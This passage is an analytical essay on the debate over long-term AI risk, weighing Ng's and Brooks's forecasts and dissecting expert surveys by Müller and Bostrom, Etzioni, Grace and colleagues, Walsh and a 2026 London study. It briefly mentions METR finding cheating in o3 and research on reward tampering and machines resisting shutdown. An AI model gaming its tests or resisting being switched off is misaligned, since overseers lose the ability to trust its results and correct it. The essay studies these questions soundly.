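Many leading researchers considered Bostrom's concerns implausible or a distraction, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Lanier was the most specific about the distraction. He thought that talk of independent artificial minds hid the millions of human translators whose examples translation programs learn from. Nobody pays them for this, and their earnings were falling. He also blamed exaggerated promises for the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew and researchers lost their careers.

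In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng wrote that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He wanted AI developers to take responsibility for the jobs their products would destroy. This objection is strongest as a point about fairness to people who are losing their livelihoods now, since the victims of a superintelligence may never exist.

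Dietterich and Horvitz argued in Communications of the ACM for putting near-term risks first without abandoning the long-term ones. Ng gave no example of misdirected money, and the sums involved suggest that there was enough money for both. The Future of Life Institute's first grants came to about $7 million, less than 1 per cent of annual spending on AI research, which Russell put in the billions.

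Long-term AI risk could compete with nearer problems for attention as well as money, because legislators and journalists can follow only a few subjects at once. Nobody in these exchanges had measured whether concern about superintelligence reduced concern about wages or privacy, or led people to take AI more seriously in general.

Russell also replied that designers would have to solve value alignment even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. This helps against the charge of distraction but weakens the insurance argument. If household robots need the same research, companies have a commercial reason to do much of it anyway, so special funding averts a smaller share of the harm. Solving value alignment also wouldn't protect the jobs of translators or drivers, since a machine that does exactly what its owner wants can still replace them.

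### The forecasts after ten years

By December 2026 some of these judgements had aged much better than others:

| Source | Judgement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks in Robohub, November 2014 | With spectacular luck, AI as purposeful as a lizard within 30 years | Not due until 2044, and Brooks gave no test for it |
| Ng in Splinter, early 2015 | Programs translate far worse than people who have read much less | General-purpose models translate fluently but still learn from far more text than a person could read |
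| Speakers at the ITIF panel, June 2015 | Superhuman machines in 5 to 150 years | The shortest estimate was wrong; the rest remain open |
| The New Yorker, November 2015 | AI can barely guide robots to open doors | Robots have improved but remain well behind software |
| Russell, June 2016 | Probably decades to plan for superintelligent machines | Too early to judge |

AI capabilities grew much faster than Ng and Brooks had led people to expect. General-purpose tools have spread, for example, and AI is now used to improve other AI systems. Brooks wrote in 2014 that nobody was really trying to connect broad knowledge of the world to a robot, but many companies are now doing so.

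Ng made a poor forecast from a correct observation about translation. Programs needed vastly more text than people did, so he inferred that human-level AI would require different methods. Models still learn less efficiently than people, but they became fluent because developers gave them so much more text and computing power. This depended on a willingness to spend, as in the case of Woolley and the Moon.

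Brooks was more accurate about embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine. According to Robohub, the third AI100 report lists it as an unsolved grand challenge.

The insurance argument's claim that AI research might succeed is therefore much harder to dismiss than it was in 2015. Ten years of progress are weaker evidence about the argument's other claims. For instance, the cheating that METR found in o3 does not show how much harm such behaviour could do on a larger scale.

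The value of the early research is just as hard to establish. Learning from human judgements became standard practice, but companies had strong commercial reasons to develop it, and nobody can know what would have happened without the grants. The method also made chatbots more useful and easier to sell, so it may have brought more powerful systems sooner.

Ng was partly right, because researchers could not test for reward tampering or resistance to shutdown until they had capable models. But if they wait until the design is known, they may have little time left. Physicists discovered fission in late 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs less than seven years later.

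## Shared signatures and surveys of AI researchers

Musk took the open letter as proof that leading AI researchers thought safety was important. Etzioni, who had signed the letter himself, told readers of MIT Technology Review that the experts saw no threat. Lists of signatories, acknowledgements and committee members show which documents people were willing to be associated with. Surveys include researchers who wrote nothing on the subject, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

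### Who was on which list

The web page of the letter that accompanied Russell and colleagues' agenda names 86 prominent signatories out of more than 8,000. Horvitz's slides name the first AI100 panel and its standing committee, 24 people in all. Eight of them either signed the letter as prominent signatories or received thanks in the agenda for their feedback:

| Name | Role in AI100 | Thanked in the agenda | On the letter's list of prominent signatories |
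|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Panel | Yes | Yes |
| David Parkes | Panel | Yes | Yes |
| Ryan Calo | Panel | Yes | No |
| Oren Etzioni | Panel | No | Yes |
| Kevin Leyton-Brown | Panel | No | Yes |
| Eric Horvitz | Standing committee | Yes | Yes |
| Alan Mackworth | Standing committee | No | Yes |
| Tom Mitchell | Standing committee | No | Yes |

The real overlap may be larger, because the list covers about one signatory in a hundred and omits even Tegmark, whose institute published the letter. The absence of Calo, Stone and Brooks therefore doesn't show that they declined to sign. The overlap also grew with later AI100 panels. Of the people on the list, Walsh sat on the second and third panels, Wooldridge led the third, and Norvig served on it.

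The acknowledgments in Russell and colleagues' research agenda are probably weak evidence of what the people thanked think about superintelligence. The agenda cites Brynjolfsson's work on automation and Calo's proposal for a federal robotics commission, both in the half about the short term. Brynjolfsson and Calo most likely commented on those passages, and someone can improve a paragraph on liability for car crashes without having a view on whether machines will resist being switched off.

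Etzioni is a better test, because his opinions are on record. The agenda quotes a 1994 paper in which he and Daniel Weld argued that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". By 2015 he had called the popular dystopian vision of AI wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He later told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. He could hold all these opinions and sign the letter in good faith, because it only recommends research on making AI robust and beneficial.

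Two other signatories of the letter, Yampolskiy and LeCun, have since expressed views that are much further apart. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, while LeCun believes it is effectively zero. Their views may have been closer in 2015.

The shared names suggest that worried researchers and sceptics were willing to work together, and members of the two groups did comment on each other's drafts and sit on the same committees. But signatures are good evidence of what signatories believe only if some people would refuse to sign the text. The statement that many prominent AI scientists signed in May 2023 is more useful, because its single sentence calls for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority.

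The letter's signatories also include Müller, Bostrom, Etzioni, Grace and Walsh, who between them ran the main polls of AI researchers from 2012 to 2017.

### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Decades before 2015, AI researchers were already divided about the risk of machines taking over. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an early 1970s poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about an eventual takeover by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41 per cent of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they would need more than 50 years to do so.

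Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom ran a poll between November 2012 and the spring of 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 answers (31 per cent). They asked respondents by what year the probability of "high-level machine intelligence" would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, defining the term as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

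| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that | Mean chance of a "bad" effect | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
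| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 13% | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The two conference groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 answers, raised that average. Among the most-cited authors and the Greek researchers, who mostly do technical work, the figure was about one in five, including only 6 to 8 per cent for an existential catastrophe. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that people who attend conferences on general intelligence are likely to expect it early. He was right about the direction of the bias, but it had only a modest effect on dates, as the most-cited authors' median was just ten years later. The groups differed more on the probability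 of catastrophe, by a factor of three.

Some sceptics refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, who replied that even formulating such a questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". To check whether people like him were missing from the results, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who had not answered and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues had, which is mildly reassuring, but three people are too few to represent the 379 who had not answered.

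### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Etzioni thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom the association elects for significant contributions, usually sustained over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question first gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and then asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows answered, or 41 per cent:

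| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Walsh names Hinton, Brooks, Norvig and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, among the respondents to Etzioni's survey. Etzioni printed comments that some of them added. One, reproduced in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, reads: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

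Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5 per cent of the Fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He inferred from this that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

The first part of that reading is reasonable, since very few of these Fellows expected superintelligence by 2041, and anyone who had called it imminent would have had to explain why. But the poll contained no question about danger. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and thought it would kill everyone would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in 2500 and thought it would be harmless. Etzioni's conclusion depends on his own assumption that nothing more than 25 years away counts as a threat.

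The poll also couldn't measure the uncertainty that matters most for the insurance argument. Even if all 54 Fellows in the largest group had thought there was a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years, their best single answer would still have been "in more than 25 years", and the published figures would have been identical.

Etzioni's results are also in tension with the AI100 report, which he helped to write and which came out in the same month. The AI100 panel suggested that superhuman robots were probably impossible. If the panel meant superintelligence, only a quarter of the Fellows who answered Etzioni's poll agreed.

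### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Russell had a particular reason to object, because he had answered the poll. In November, Dafoe and Russell wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and had been counted among the experts who saw no threat. One counterexample does not show how many of the other 53 who gave that answer were worried, but it shows that Etzioni was wrong to treat the answer as evidence that a respondent saw no threat.

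Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close. Bostrom had written that the experts he surveyed underestimated the probability that it would arrive late. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published by the World Economic Forum, had already made the same comparison. The article predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but still called for research to start.

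Dafoe and Russell then claimed that the two surveys were "entirely consistent". Their dates nearly agree. The typical most-cited author in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave human-level AI an even chance by 2050, and superintelligence an even chance of following within another 30 years. Someone with those expectations would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. The surveys agree less on the share of sceptics. A quarter of the Fellows answered "never", whereas in the earlier poll only 4 per cent of respondents said that human-level AI would never reach a 50 per cent probability, and 16.5 per cent said it would never reach 90 per cent. The two questions concern different levels of ability, which may explain the gap, but the Fellows could also have been more sceptical.

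Dafoe and Russell's main evidence about danger is selective. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. They didn't mention that only 29 of the 100 had answered, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. They also combined the two worst outcomes, "on balance bad" and existential catastrophe, though the first might mean a world with high unemployment and little privacy. The 29 respondents gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent. That is still striking from a field's leading researchers, and quoting it would have made a more careful case.

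Dafoe and Russell suggested, half in jest, that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline would also misread the poll, in the opposite direction from his. The poll apparently offered no "probably never" or "don't know" option, so a Fellow who thought superintelligence slightly more likely than not had to choose a date.

Etzioni's response of 2 November conceded little about the inference. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that scientists should assess claims about risk "based on data", and left the remaining differences to time. But he had collected data only about dates. By then Dafoe had helped to run a much larger survey that included questions about danger, although he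 and Russell did not cite it in their reply.

### What machine-learning researchers thought of Russell's argument

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers from 3 May to 28 June 2016 and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in the field, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. They offered payment and left the subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting only people with strong views.

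"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" used a much stricter definition of human-level AI than Müller and Bostrom had: machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On average, respondents gave this a 50 per cent chance within 45 years and a 10 per cent chance within nine.

One group of questions concerned Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objective. Respondents first read an extract from his 2014 comment on Edge, including the passage on unconstrained variables and King Midas. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the first question was "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?", with two "no" options and three "yes" options. Two thirds of respondents considered the problem at least moderately important. The next question was how valuable it was to work on the problem "today, compared to other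 problems in AI". Only a third considered it at least as valuable as working on other problems.

Grace took these answers as broad support for both the premises and the conclusions of arguments for AI safety. The first answer supports her on the premises, though perhaps less strongly than it seems, because respondents had just read one side's case without a reply, and the middle option on the scale was a yes. The second answer is much closer to Ng's position, since about two thirds of the machine-learning researchers who answered thought other problems were more worth working on, at least for now.

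When Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked AI researchers about safety research in general, 48 per cent wanted society to give it higher priority and 12 per cent wanted lower. The survey's broad definition included work on making machine-learning systems easier for people to understand, formal verification, policy research and long-term existential risk, so a researcher could want more safety research without worrying about superintelligence.

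They also asked about the outcome of human-level AI, again assuming it would exist. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one, "e.g., human extinction". The median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching human level. These answers fit neither Etzioni's headline nor an expectation of disaster, since the typical respondent expected AI to benefit humanity but saw some chance of something like extinction.

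### Fellows and conference authors

Etzioni surveyed Fellows from every branch of AI, most of whom had been prominent for a decade or more. Grace surveyed conference authors with a median career of six years, who worked in the branch that was advancing fastest. The Fellows had seen earlier waves of optimism fail, which might have improved their judgment or made them slower to recognise a success. The conference authors knew the new methods at first hand but had less experience of research programmes stalling.

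In Grace's sample, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when respondents thought human-level AI would arrive. The region where they had studied as undergraduates was a far better predictor. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

In early 2017 Walsh surveyed a broader group of 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which required a machine only to match a typical human in most professions. The median year for an even chance of such a machine was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists, and 2039 among 548 readers of a news article about poker-playing software. Grace's machine-learning researchers gave 2057 when she asked them in the same form. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues described the two surveys' questions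 as almost identical and the results as very close, but Walsh had asked about an easier achievement. His experts still gave slightly later dates, so researchers outside machine learning were probably somewhat more cautious.

On danger there is no such comparison to make. Nobody asked the Fellows about Russell's argument or the chance of extinction.

### The people who didn't answer

Most of the people invited to each of these polls did not reply. In Etzioni's poll, 25 per cent of the 80 Fellows who replied answered "never". Had the other 113 also replied, the share could have been anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of them chose "never", to 69 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with the 80 replies.

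Grace, Salvatier and colleagues compared the people who answered their survey with about 400 who did not. They described the differences as small, but those who answered averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, while those who did not averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years. The survey therefore leaned towards more junior researchers. This probably had little effect on the forecasts, since neither citations nor years in the field predicted the dates people gave. It might have affected the answers about safety, where opinions could differ more between generations.

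In 2023, Grace invited about 20,000 researchers to a later round of the survey, and Dietterich declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume human-level AI would be built (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funders to pay for research that did.

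The objection about assumptions is a good objection to the question on long-run outcomes, which assumes that human-level AI will exist. A researcher who gives human-level AI a 40 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad result if it does, puts the overall risk from it at 2 per cent. But the 2023 survey also included a question, without that assumption, on the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was again 5 per cent.

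Researchers who decline to answer a survey may still care about AI risk. Dietterich declined, but he had been the second person to sign the open letter and had spent years working on robust AI. A survey without answers from people like him will miss some of the most informed opinion about risk.

### How the wording changed the answers

Even researchers who do answer surveys can give very different figures for nearly the same thing. In 2016, Grace's team asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. But respondents put the first date 45 years away and the second 122 years away. The median probability they gave for the next 20 years was 10 per cent for all tasks and 0.01 per cent for all occupations, according to AI Impacts.

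Answers about extinction have a similar flaw. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked one group how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or disempowerment. They asked another group how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The second scenario is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable, yet the median answer was 10 per cent for the second and 5 per cent for the first. Describing a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

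In the most extreme case, a related study that Grace and colleagues cite against their own results, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but their median of 5 per cent may still partly reflect the habit of choosing a round number for "unlikely but not impossible". That figure is better evidence that most researchers would not dismiss the danger than that they had estimated its size.

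### Surveys since 2023

The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals, with a response rate of 15 per cent. It repeated many of the 2016 questions, so it shows what had moved after the arrival of ChatGPT:

| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 2047 |
| Median chance of machines vastly better than people within two years of that | 10% | 10% |
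| Median view of the argument for an intelligence explosion | About an even chance that it is correct | The same |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted society to give safety research higher priority | 48% | 70% |

Nearly all of the change in the date came after 2022, when the aggregate forecast was still 2060. The researchers now expected powerful AI sooner and wanted more done about safety, but they were no more pessimistic about how it would turn out.

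Many researchers still took Russell's argument seriously in 2023. That year, 41 per cent called the problem it describes very important, another 13 per cent put it among the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. They still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems. Of the 671 people Grace and colleagues asked, 55 per cent attributed concerns about future risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

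In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London reported a result that seems to contradict these findings. They analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, collected in June and July 2024. They criticised Grace's surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk, and instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named hype, and 4 per cent named alignment and control.

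O'Donovan and colleagues treated the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. It is a useful corrective for anyone who thinks AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But their question measured which worry comes first, whereas Grace's measured how likely people think a catastrophe is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and thinks a flood of false information is almost certain could easily name false information. Grace's respondents ranked their concerns in much the same way. In 2023, 86 per cent of them said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed.

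The London survey is larger than Grace's but not clearly more representative. Invitations went to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and about 5.3 per cent finished it. The sample also included scientists from other fields who apply AI, and social scientists who study it.

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise other recent surveys with similarly mixed results. In one of 2,352 AI scientists, the largest group (41 per cent) saw both high risks and high benefits, and only about 10 per cent were sceptical of the technology. In another, of 475 AAAI members, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and 77 per cent prioritised systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly. Most of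 these AAAI members still agreed with Ng and Brooks, who had expected human-level AI to need new ideas.

Grace ran another round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon". The largest published surveys therefore record what researchers thought in 2023 and 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI.
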